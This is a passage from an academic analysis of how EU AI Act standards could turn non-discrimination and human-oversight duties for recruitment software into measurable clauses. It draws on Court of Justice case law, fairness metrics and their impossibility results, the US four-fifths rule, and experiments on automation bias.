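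Hart's account suggests a deeper objection. He named two obstacles to complete rules, ignorance of facts and unsettled aims, and prediction helps mainly with the first. Software might forecast how many good applicants a hiring system will reject at each possible threshold. Turning those forecasts into a command also requires weights for how bad each kind of error is, and a goal such as "avoid discrimination" does not supply them. Developers could train the software to imitate past court decisions, but no court has yet ruled on the Act's duties for recruitment systems. Whoever set those weights would be making the choice that a standards committee faces now, but where fewer people could see it.

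### What a comparison of costs leaves out

The break-even calculation comes out the same whether a parliament, a public agency or a private committee writes the rule. It also adds up costs that fall on different people. A rule may save a provider 3 per case and cost a rejected applicant 20, and a favourable total does not show that the applicant should bear that loss. Kennedy denied that any neutral calculation could settle the choice between rules and open norms, because he thought the choice reflected conflicting views of how much people owe one another.

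Schauer treats rules largely as a way of allocating power. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might have good evidence that thirty-five would serve the purpose better, but it cannot act on it because the power to revise the rule lies elsewhere. Similarly, a police officer may be right that an unauthorised wiretap would do more good than harm and still have no authority to make the exception.

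The same question arises if a standards body sets the tolerable gap in a hiring system and gets the figure wrong. Economists can estimate the cost of the mistake, but who was entitled to choose the figure and who may change it depend on which decisions EU law reserves to the legislature.

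## Non-discrimination as a measurable clause

It helps to ask whether any fixed gap in a hiring system could capture what EU law means by discrimination before asking who may set the tolerable gap. The AI Act does not define the term. Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so providers must consult older equality directives and the judgments of the Court of Justice.

### The legal test, step by step

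Suppose the recruitment software marks down applicants who have spent more than a year out of work. It has no data on applicants' sex, but more women than men have such gaps, often because of childcare. Marking down these gaps looks more like indirect than direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, though an employer may still use the criterion if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It requires no intent, as Meding notes in *It's complicated* (2025), and an employer can justify it only under narrow exceptions, though these are wider for age.

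The claimant must first name a protected ground. The main directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list that includes property and social origin, but it mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Poor applicants therefore have little EU law to rely on against a private employer. Roy and Papadopoulos, in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025), cite a 2019 survey which found that ten member states protected some form of social or economic status in their own law. A standard for the whole Union would have to ignore those national grounds or extend them to seventeen countries that had not adopted them.

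Next, the court has to decide whom to compare. The pool could be everyone who applied, only applicants with the required qualifications, or everyone who might have applied. In *Seymour-Smith* (C-167/97, 1999), the pool was the national workforce. The British government had raised the time an employee had to work before claiming unfair dismissal from one year to two. Two women who lost their jobs before reaching two years argued that fewer women than men could meet the condition. In 1985, when the change took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it.

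The Court of Justice had to say whether that gap was big enough to count as a disadvantage. It asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women qualified, and thought the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. But it added that a smaller gap could be enough if it stayed fairly constant over a long period, and it left the decision to the British courts. By 1991 the figures were 74.5% and 67.4%. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, split three to two on whether a gap of seven to nine points was considerable, even though all five judges had the same statistics and guidance. The majority found the disparity large enough.

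EU directives adopted since 2000 use the phrase "particular disadvantage", which is no easier to turn into a number. In *CHEZ* (C-83/14), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district. The Court held in 2015 that a disadvantage need not be serious or especially obvious to count as "particular".

Once the claimant has shown a disadvantage, the employer has to justify it under the test the Court set out in *Bilka* (170/84) in 1986. A German department store gave part-time workers a company pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 of 20 years. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse shifts in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. The Court ruled that if the exclusion affected far more women than men, the store had to show that the exclusion met a real business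 need and was appropriate and necessary to meet it. The Court left the German court to decide whether the store's reasons were good enough.

Necessity depends on the alternatives. Suppose one version of the recruitment software finds 80% of suitable applicants and shortlists women at 70% of the men's rate, while another finds 78% and shortlists women at 85% of the men's rate. Engineers can measure all four figures, and a standard could sensibly require a provider to look for such alternatives and record them. But whether the extra two percentage points make the wider gap "necessary" depends on how much performance the employer must give up to narrow it, and the Court has never quantified that trade-off.

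The Court has, however, ruled out statistical accuracy as a sufficient defence. An EU directive let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09) the Court struck down this exemption with effect from 21 December 2012, because an exemption with no end date defeated the directive's own aim of equal premiums. Under the ruling, a prediction can be statistically sound and still be unlawful, though not every use of sex in a calculation is forbidden. This matters because some fairness metrics test little more than whether predictions are equally sound for each group.

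### Three fairness metrics

Computer scientists usually test for discrimination by comparing results across groups. Call an applicant suitable if they would do the job well, and call the share of suitable applicants in a group its base rate. The three most common comparisons are:

- **Demographic parity:** the software shortlists the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** in each group, the software rejects the same share of suitable applicants (the false-negative rate, FNR) and shortlists the same share of unsuitable ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). This is also known as equalised odds.
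- **Predictive parity:** the same share of the people shortlisted from each group is suitable (the positive predictive value, PPV).

Demographic parity comes closest to what the Court did in *Seymour-Smith*, where it compared the shares of men and women who met a condition. Equal error rates and predictive parity require a record of who was suitable. An employer never observes how the people it rejected would have performed, and its records of the people it hired may reflect the prejudices of past managers.

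When base rates differ, the metrics conflict. In a group of *N* applicants with base rate *p*, the software shortlists *p*(1 − FNR)*N* suitable people. For each of them, the shortlist also contains (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people. Dividing the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist by all (1 − *p*)*N* unsuitable applicants gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, while half of group A and a fifth of group B are suitable. The false-positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group B. An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

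The table below uses 1,000 applicants from each group. Group A's results stay fixed, and the other columns show how the software would have to treat group B to satisfy each metric.

| | Group A | B, predictive parity and equal FNR | B, equal error rates | B, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | at most 200 of 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 | 160 of 800 | at least 300 of 800 |
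| Share of group shortlisted | 50% | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | at least 37.5% |
| Share of shortlist that is suitable | 80% | 80% | 50% | at most 40% |

A provider could truthfully advertise the software in the second column as equally precise for both groups, even though it shortlists group B at less than half the rate of group A. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever metric makes the system look fair. A standard would invite this if it required providers to report a fairness metric but let them choose the metric.

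### What the impossibility results prove

Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which deals with a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher-risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. The developer replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both races. Because recorded reoffending differed between the races, the program could not have satisfied both sides unless it made no mistakes.

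*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result. It considers three fairness conditions. A score of 70% must mean a 70% chance of a positive outcome in every group. The average score among people who turn out positive must be the same in every group, and so must the average among people who turn out negative. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. It can nearly meet them only if one of those two exceptions nearly holds.

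These are mathematical proofs, so better software cannot avoid their limits unless its predictions are nearly perfect. They apply equally to human recruiters and do not show that AI is less fair than the people it replaces. A standard that required exact equality on all the metrics would usually be impossible to meet.

The proofs do not determine which metric to give up, and they leave room for tolerances. If the base rates are 0.50 and 0.45 instead of 0.50 and 0.20, the false-positive rates in the example become 20% and 16.4%, and a clause that allowed gaps of up to five points would be easy to satisfy. The severity of the conflict therefore depends on how far apart the base rates are, which varies from job to job.

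The proofs also don't explain why base rates differ. If managers used to underrate women, fewer women will appear suitable in the training data, and software with equal error rates will reproduce the managers' view. Roy and Papadopoulos show the effect with Adult, a widely used set of American census records for testing how well software predicts who earns more than $50,000. Women reach that income at about 0.36 times the men's rate. A model trained to find high earners equally well in both sexes still predicted high incomes for far fewer women than men. A model trained for demographic parity predicted high incomes for 25.9% of women and 27.9% of men, largely by making more false-positive errors for women. These predictions are errors if the software is meant to predict actual incomes, but may not be if it is meant to correct an unjust income gap.

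The law also limits how a provider can close a gap. Lowering the pass mark for the disadvantaged group can close it, but this treats individuals differently because of their sex or ethnicity. In *Kalanke* (C-450/93), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall* (C-409/95), it accepted a similar preference that allowed for exceptions in individual cases. A clause requiring demographic parity could push providers towards the kind of automatic preference the Court rejected in *Kalanke*.

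### Can fairness be automated?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that no metric can reproduce the European legal test for discrimination. They reviewed the case law and found no consistent threshold for an unlawful disparity, and no fixed method for choosing the comparison group or the relevant evidence. Judges settle these points case by case, partly by intuition. They think the law is deliberately flexible so that it can respond to local circumstances and new forms of disadvantage. Intuition is less useful when algorithms are involved, because they may sort people by patterns that nobody would recognise as unfair, and a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination.

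"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" proposes that developers routinely report one statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for judges and regulators to interpret. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones within categories that might legitimately explain the difference, and averages the results, weighted by category size. Amazon has built it into its bias-testing software.

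In an invented example, a company recruits for an engineering department, which accepts half of its applicants, and a legal department, which accepts a tenth.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Legal | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Whole company | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 30% | 59% |

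Across the company, women make up 59% of the rejected applicants and 30% of the accepted ones, a disparity of 29 percentage points. Within each department the disparity is zero, so the conditional figure is also zero. If the company has more vacancies for engineers, the conditional figure seems more informative.

But the result depends on which categories count as legitimate. In *Bilka*, the store treated all part-timers alike and all full-timers alike, whatever their sex. Comparing men and women within each category would have shown no disparity, even though the women were complaining about the distinction between part-time and full-time work. Choosing the categories therefore means deciding in advance what the employer may use as a justification. The statistic is safe to use as evidence only if someone other than the provider can challenge that choice.

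Results from Roy and Papadopoulos point to another weakness, which is that a single figure for sex can miss other disparities. They trained a model to give men and women similar results within each occupation, and it produced positive predictions for 24% of women and 28% of men. But among people outside the top 5% for capital gains, its false-positive rate was 14.1% for women and 1.2% for men. The model also strongly favoured people of either sex in that top 5%.

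*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) argues that lawyers too readily treat biased software as indirect discrimination, when some of it is direct. In *Dekker* (C-177/88), for instance, the Court held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. If software relies on a proxy tied that closely to a protected group, the employer generally cannot defend its use by pointing to a legitimate aim, and a small disparity is not a defence.

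The word "cannot" in the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper is also too strong for their evidence. They show that European judges have not fixed a threshold and have reasons not to. A legislature could still fix one if it accepted some wrong results in exchange for certainty, and American regulators have done something close to that.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate is generally regarded by the agencies as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants, the agencies would generally regard hiring fewer than 40% of female applicants as such evidence.

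This is the best evidence that a clause on discrimination can be measurable. The guidelines settle three of the five decisions that go into a specification: what to measure, where to set the threshold, and which group to use for comparison. Anyone with the hiring figures can do the calculation and will get the same answer. Employers and software companies have used this calculation for decades.

The agencies never meant the calculation to be conclusive, though. Suppose an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8 and satisfy the rule, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If a large employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap. The guidelines let agencies overlook a larger difference that rests on small numbers and act on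 a smaller one that is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices observed that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts.

The rule also does not specify which stage of selection to examine. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result did not excuse the test, because the law protects each candidate whom the test shut out. The same problem arises when software ranks CVs before a human conducts interviews.

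A hiring procedure that clearly fails the test can still be legal if the employer shows that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, much as the store in *Bilka* could try to justify its policy. The threshold only determines when an employer has to explain itself. This makes its arbitrariness easier to accept, but the rule then depends on somebody asking for the explanation. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

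The figures from *Seymour-Smith* would pass a four-fifths test based on the share of people who qualified for protection from unfair dismissal. That share was 68.9% for women and 77.4% for men, a ratio of 0.89. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed to qualify, so women were 38% more likely to go without protection. A four-fifths test applied to those shares would give 22.6/31.1, or 0.73, and the condition would fail. The American guidelines specify selection rates, so the first calculation applies to American employers. The Court of Justice told national courts to look at both the people who can meet a condition and those who cannot.

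If a cited European standard used the four-fifths rule as its limit on bias, software with the *Seymour-Smith* figures would gain a presumption of conformity, even though the House of Lords found that disparity large enough to need justification. The rule would do less damage if it only required providers with ratios below 0.8 to investigate and give reasons, without granting the rest a presumption that their software was free of discrimination.

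### What the draft bias standard specifies

Standards bodies' completed documents on bias set no such limit. A technical report from CEN/CLC (2023), TR 24027, describes sources of bias, from confirmation bias in people to statistical bias in data. A specification from ISO/IEC (2024), TS 12791, lists techniques for reducing unwanted bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, observe that the published documents avoid the questions of what bias is and how far to reduce it, which are politically sensitive for an international body. European committees have the advantage of a shared body of fundamental rights law, but Davis and Schmidt still see a risk that the committees' standards will be too vague to help or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems.

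JTC 21's draft, prEN 18283, is meant to go further and set requirements. It covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system, and bias from the algorithm's design. James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible, outlined the version of 25 June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). That version had clauses on managing bias, a process for assessing it in datasets, and methods for reducing it in raw data and labels. The clause on how to measure bias carried the note "help welcomed".

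The outline suggests that the standard mostly prescribes procedures, and the hardest part was still unresolved four years after JTC 21 began work. The committee has since revised the text, so the current draft may include more on measurement.

The scope also contains a phrase that could matter more than any metric. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry for a draft dated November 2026, states that the document includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The ETUC newsletter describes the scope more narrowly, as bias that the provider or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer) did not intend. But discrimination law also covers disadvantages that a company wants. The store in *Bilka* deliberately excluded part-timers, and a provider may choose to mark down career gaps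 because its customers ask for it. On the narrow reading, such a criterion falls outside the bias standard because it works as specified. DIN's word "includes" allows a broader reading, and the final text ought to settle which one applies.

Some engineers want the standard to contain numbers. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the Act has no quantifiable fairness metrics and argue that the resulting legal risk will deter investment. They propose a public dashboard on which companies would report several metrics each year. This would standardise the reporting but leave the user to select fairness criteria that suit the application. Their paper also shows why agreed definitions would be useful. It defines equalised odds as equal true-positive and false-negative rates, but these are the same condition, because the two rates always add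 up to one. The usual definition requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates. A committee could settle definitions, formulas and minimum sample sizes without making any serious value judgment.

### Where the AI Act and discrimination law diverge

A standard can only give a presumption of conformity with what the AI Act requires, and the Act requires less than discrimination law does. Meding points out that Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data, which are inputs, whereas fairness metrics and discrimination claims mostly concern outputs. Article 15 covers biased outputs, but only where a system keeps learning after release and its outputs could influence its later inputs. A standards committee bound by the Act might therefore be unable to require equal outputs from hiring software that doesn't keep learning after release, even if it defined them well.

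This reading is probably too strict in practice. A provider can hardly tell whether a bias in the data is "likely" to lead to discrimination without running the software and checking its outputs. Annex IV of the Act also requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. But a duty to document a disparity is weaker than a duty to reduce it, and Meding is right that the Act never clearly states a general duty to reduce disparities in outputs.

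Researchers have not filled the gap either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats two questions as open: which biases in data lead to discriminatory models, and what evidence would show that a provider had made enough effort to find and correct them. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that neither the AI Act nor the amendment that postponed its duties specifies how to measure bias, which leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and, in the end, whoever interprets discrimination law.

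Measurement also needs data that many providers lack. To compare ethnic groups, a provider has to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. As enacted in 2024, Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data if doing so was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias and other data would not suffice. Davenport explained in 2025 that the committee was not standardising this paragraph, partly because it grants a permission rather than imposing a requirement, and partly because nobody on the committee knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". The phrase closely resembles the necessity test in *Bilka*.

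Discrimination is harder to measure in small groups. Seven yes-or-no characteristics produce 128 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 applicants would contain fewer than eight people per combination on average. A provider could easily miss that its software treats older women badly if it treats women and older people well overall. The law is little help, because in *Parris* (C-443/15) the Court of Justice declined to recognise discrimination on a combination of grounds where neither ground amounted to discrimination on its own.

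Finally, the provider tests the product, but discrimination law applies to how an employer uses it. Suppose the provider's test data contain equal shares of suitable men and women, and the software has false-positive and false-negative rates of 20% for both. It would shortlist half of each sex and satisfy all three metrics. Now suppose that, according to an employer's records, half of its male applicants and a fifth of its female applicants are suitable. At the same error rates, the software would shortlist 50% of the men and 32% of the women. Even if the provider had followed the bias standard in every detail, the employer would still have to justify the gap in court.

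## Human oversight as a measurable clause

An employer facing such a claim would probably point out that a recruiter checks the software's ranking before rejecting anyone. The AI Act also relies on people to catch what the product gets wrong. Under Article 14, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. An auditor can easily confirm that somebody checks the output, but it is much harder to find out whether the checking does any good.

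### What the provider and the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider of recruitment software might build a screen that shows why each applicant got their rank, and instruct employers to have a second recruiter reread a sample of rejected CVs.

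The article then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For each ability, the table gives one example of evidence that the means exist and one of evidence that they work.

| The overseer must be able to | The means exist | The means work |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | A manual and a training record | The overseer notices when the system starts to malfunction |
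| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the screen | The overseer rejects wrong recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation beside each score | The overseer draws the right conclusion from it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override button | Most overrides correct a mistake |
| Intervene or stop the system | A stop button | The overseer presses it in time and the system halts safely |

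Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without thinking. The article only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it, and people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it.

Article 14 sets a number only in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this rule does not cover police, migration, border or asylum systems where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

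The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here an employer, to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk. But it remains free to organise its own resources. If it gives a recruiter 20 seconds per CV, oversight may fail however good the interface is, and the provider's conformity assessment will not detect the problem because it takes place before the sale.

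*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. This fits the article's list of abilities but gives little weight to the word "effectively". An override button that people mostly press at the wrong moment does not serve Article 14's stated aim of reducing risk. But no provider can guarantee how every employer's staff will perform. A reasonable reading is that people who have the specified training and follow the instructions should catch enough errors to make the system safer. "Enough" is still an open norm, but it refers to a testable result.

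### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance. The cheaper one is a checklist. An auditor confirms that the overseer has learned about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Auditors already check other software this way. But the list can never be complete, because an auditor could always add another item, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. A company can also tick every box without reducing any risk.

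*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist of guiding questions for recruitment systems built on large language models. Two auditors would probably agree on whether more than one person oversees each case, and on whether overseers can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptional cases. They might well disagree on whether the interface is "designed to support effective oversight", because that question repeats the open norm it should make precise.

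The alternative is an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether those people notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, such as by giving two groups different explanations of the same scores. Such experiments produce evidence about results, but Langer and colleagues warn that they take a lot of money and expertise. Findings from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

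Experimenters also need to know which outputs are wrong. Conflicting fairness metrics make this harder, as Langer and colleagues note, and so does the lack of performance data on rejected applicants. Experimenters can plant errors, such as a clearly qualified applicant at the bottom of the ranking, but then they mainly learn how well people catch obvious mistakes.

A test may also contain too few errors to measure an overseer's catch rate precisely. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a test with 1,000 outputs contains only 50 errors. An overseer who catches 30 of them has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. Planting more errors would narrow that range, but it might also make overseers more alert than they would be at work, where errors are rarer.

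Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But the checklist can give a clear result even when oversight is ineffective, for example if there is a stop button and everyone has a training certificate. It would be safer to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much harm an uncaught error could do.

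### What experiments have found

Doubts about human oversight predate the AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green concluded that people could not do what these policies expected, and that the policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get democratic approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

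For a later Joint Research Centre experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a paid task, such as adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

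The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive it from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, than the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The professionals had received a warning much more specific than a general reminder about automation bias, but it did not prevent this discrimination.

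Yet the professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. Both AIs still had some influence, and a weak influence that always favours men can produce a large gap over thousands of decisions.

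The payments limit what the experiment can show. The professionals earned money for picking applicants who performed well but nothing for treating applicants equally, so they had little reason to correct the generic AI's bias. But many recruiters are in a similar position. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends continuous monitoring of the decisions that people and AI make together.

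Participants in an American experiment followed AI advice much more often. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, University of Washington researchers asked them to pick three of five candidates for interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled each candidate's race. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. The participants were members of the public whom the researchers had found online, although TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* calls them recruiters.

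The designs may explain much of the difference. When four candidates are equally good, people can follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, whereas the European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. If so, a provider could get a good or bad result by choosing which applicants to show, and a standard would have to specify the test cases as well as the method.

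*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee ligament tears on scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because the figure is only a share of those errors, we can't tell from it whether the clinicians made more or fewer errors than they would have made without the AI.

### An overseer who adds errors

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. The overseer corrects 60% of the errors, which is 30, and leaves 20. But the overseer also wrongly overrides 10% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 95 errors. The number of errors rises from 50 to 115, and accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%.

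This overseer could satisfy every item on a checklist. The log would show 125 overrides, which looks diligent, but only 30 of them were right. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would leave 50 errors. An auditor who used the number of overrides as a sign of effective oversight would therefore rate this overseer above the colleague, even though the overseer leaves more errors.

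More generally, suppose a share *e* of outputs is wrong and the overseer corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 5% and *c* at 60%, *f* must be below about 3.2%. The same overseer does better with a worse system:

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after oversight |
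|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 190 |

The break-even point is about 143 wrong outputs. As providers improve their systems, an overseer whose skills stay the same becomes more likely to do net harm. A standard that prescribed one form of oversight for all systems would not account for this.

The two kinds of error may not be equally bad, as with a missed melanoma and a false alarm. In the first example, oversight is worthwhile only if the benefit of correcting one error outweighs the harm of introducing about 3.2 new ones (95 new errors divided by 30 corrected). If all 1,000 outputs are rejections and the overseer can only move people from the rejected pile to the interview list, every correction reverses a wrongful rejection and every new error adds a needless interview. An applicant would probably accept that exchange,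 while an employer might not.

### How courts judge human involvement

The Court of Justice has approached the question mainly through data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with some exceptions, decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

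In *SCHUFA* (*OQ v Land Hessen*, C-634/21), decided by the CJEU in 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. The agency refused to disclose how it weighted the factors in her credit score and said its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank usually could not.

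The Court relied on what lenders did with the score, so having a bank employee at the end of the process did not help SCHUFA. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact. But the Court did not specify how closely a lender must follow a score to draw on it "strongly". A standards committee could pick a figure, such as 95% agreement, but lenders could reach it either because nobody checks the score or because they check it and it is nearly always right.

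An employer who adds a recruiter with real power to decide may escape the GDPR's ban, but the software still has to meet Article 14 of the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in 2022, comes closer to describing what good oversight involves. It concerned an EU directive under which police units screen airline passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review each automated match before the unit passes it on. This review was important because at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong.

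The Court required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking the match and judging whether the screening was discriminatory. Reviewers had to document their work so that others could check its lawfulness, and authorities had to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the computer's result where relevant. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human review. It noted that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result.

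Most of these conditions are procedures that an auditor could check, and the Court did not demand a minimum catch rate. With so many false matches, even a mediocre reviewer reduces errors. If 500 of 600 matches are wrong, the overseer from the example would clear 300 of the 500 wrongly matched passengers, but would also clear 10 of the 100 genuine suspects. Errors would fall from 500 to 210, although a security official would be unlikely to give a missed terrorist and a delayed traveller the same weight.

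### Dignity and responsibility

If the overseer of the recruitment software raises errors from 50 to 115 and no training helps, removing the overseer would reduce errors. Many people would still object to leaving the decision to software. Someone who loses a job or a loan has an interest in another person considering their case, including circumstances that the software has no field for. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw this as their main contribution. Teodorescu and colleagues associate oversight with dignity, legitimacy and accountability, but warn that people often do it badly.

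The GDPR protects part of this interest directly. Even where it allows an automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. These rights also matter to someone who was correctly rejected, because they can find out why and respond.

Responsibility is a separate reason to require human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which is met when one can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. Without such a person, it is hard to hold anyone to account. A recruiter who has 20 seconds per CV and no authority to disagree does not meet the condition. Naming that recruiter as the overseer gives the company someone to blame, which is close to what Green feared.

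A standard can support these aims with clauses that an auditor can check. It could require that the overseer read the applicant's own statement, have the power to reverse a rejection without a manager's approval, and give written reasons. Meeting these requirements would not prove that the overseer thought seriously about the case. Dignity also does not justify an unlimited number of extra errors, since other applicants bear them.

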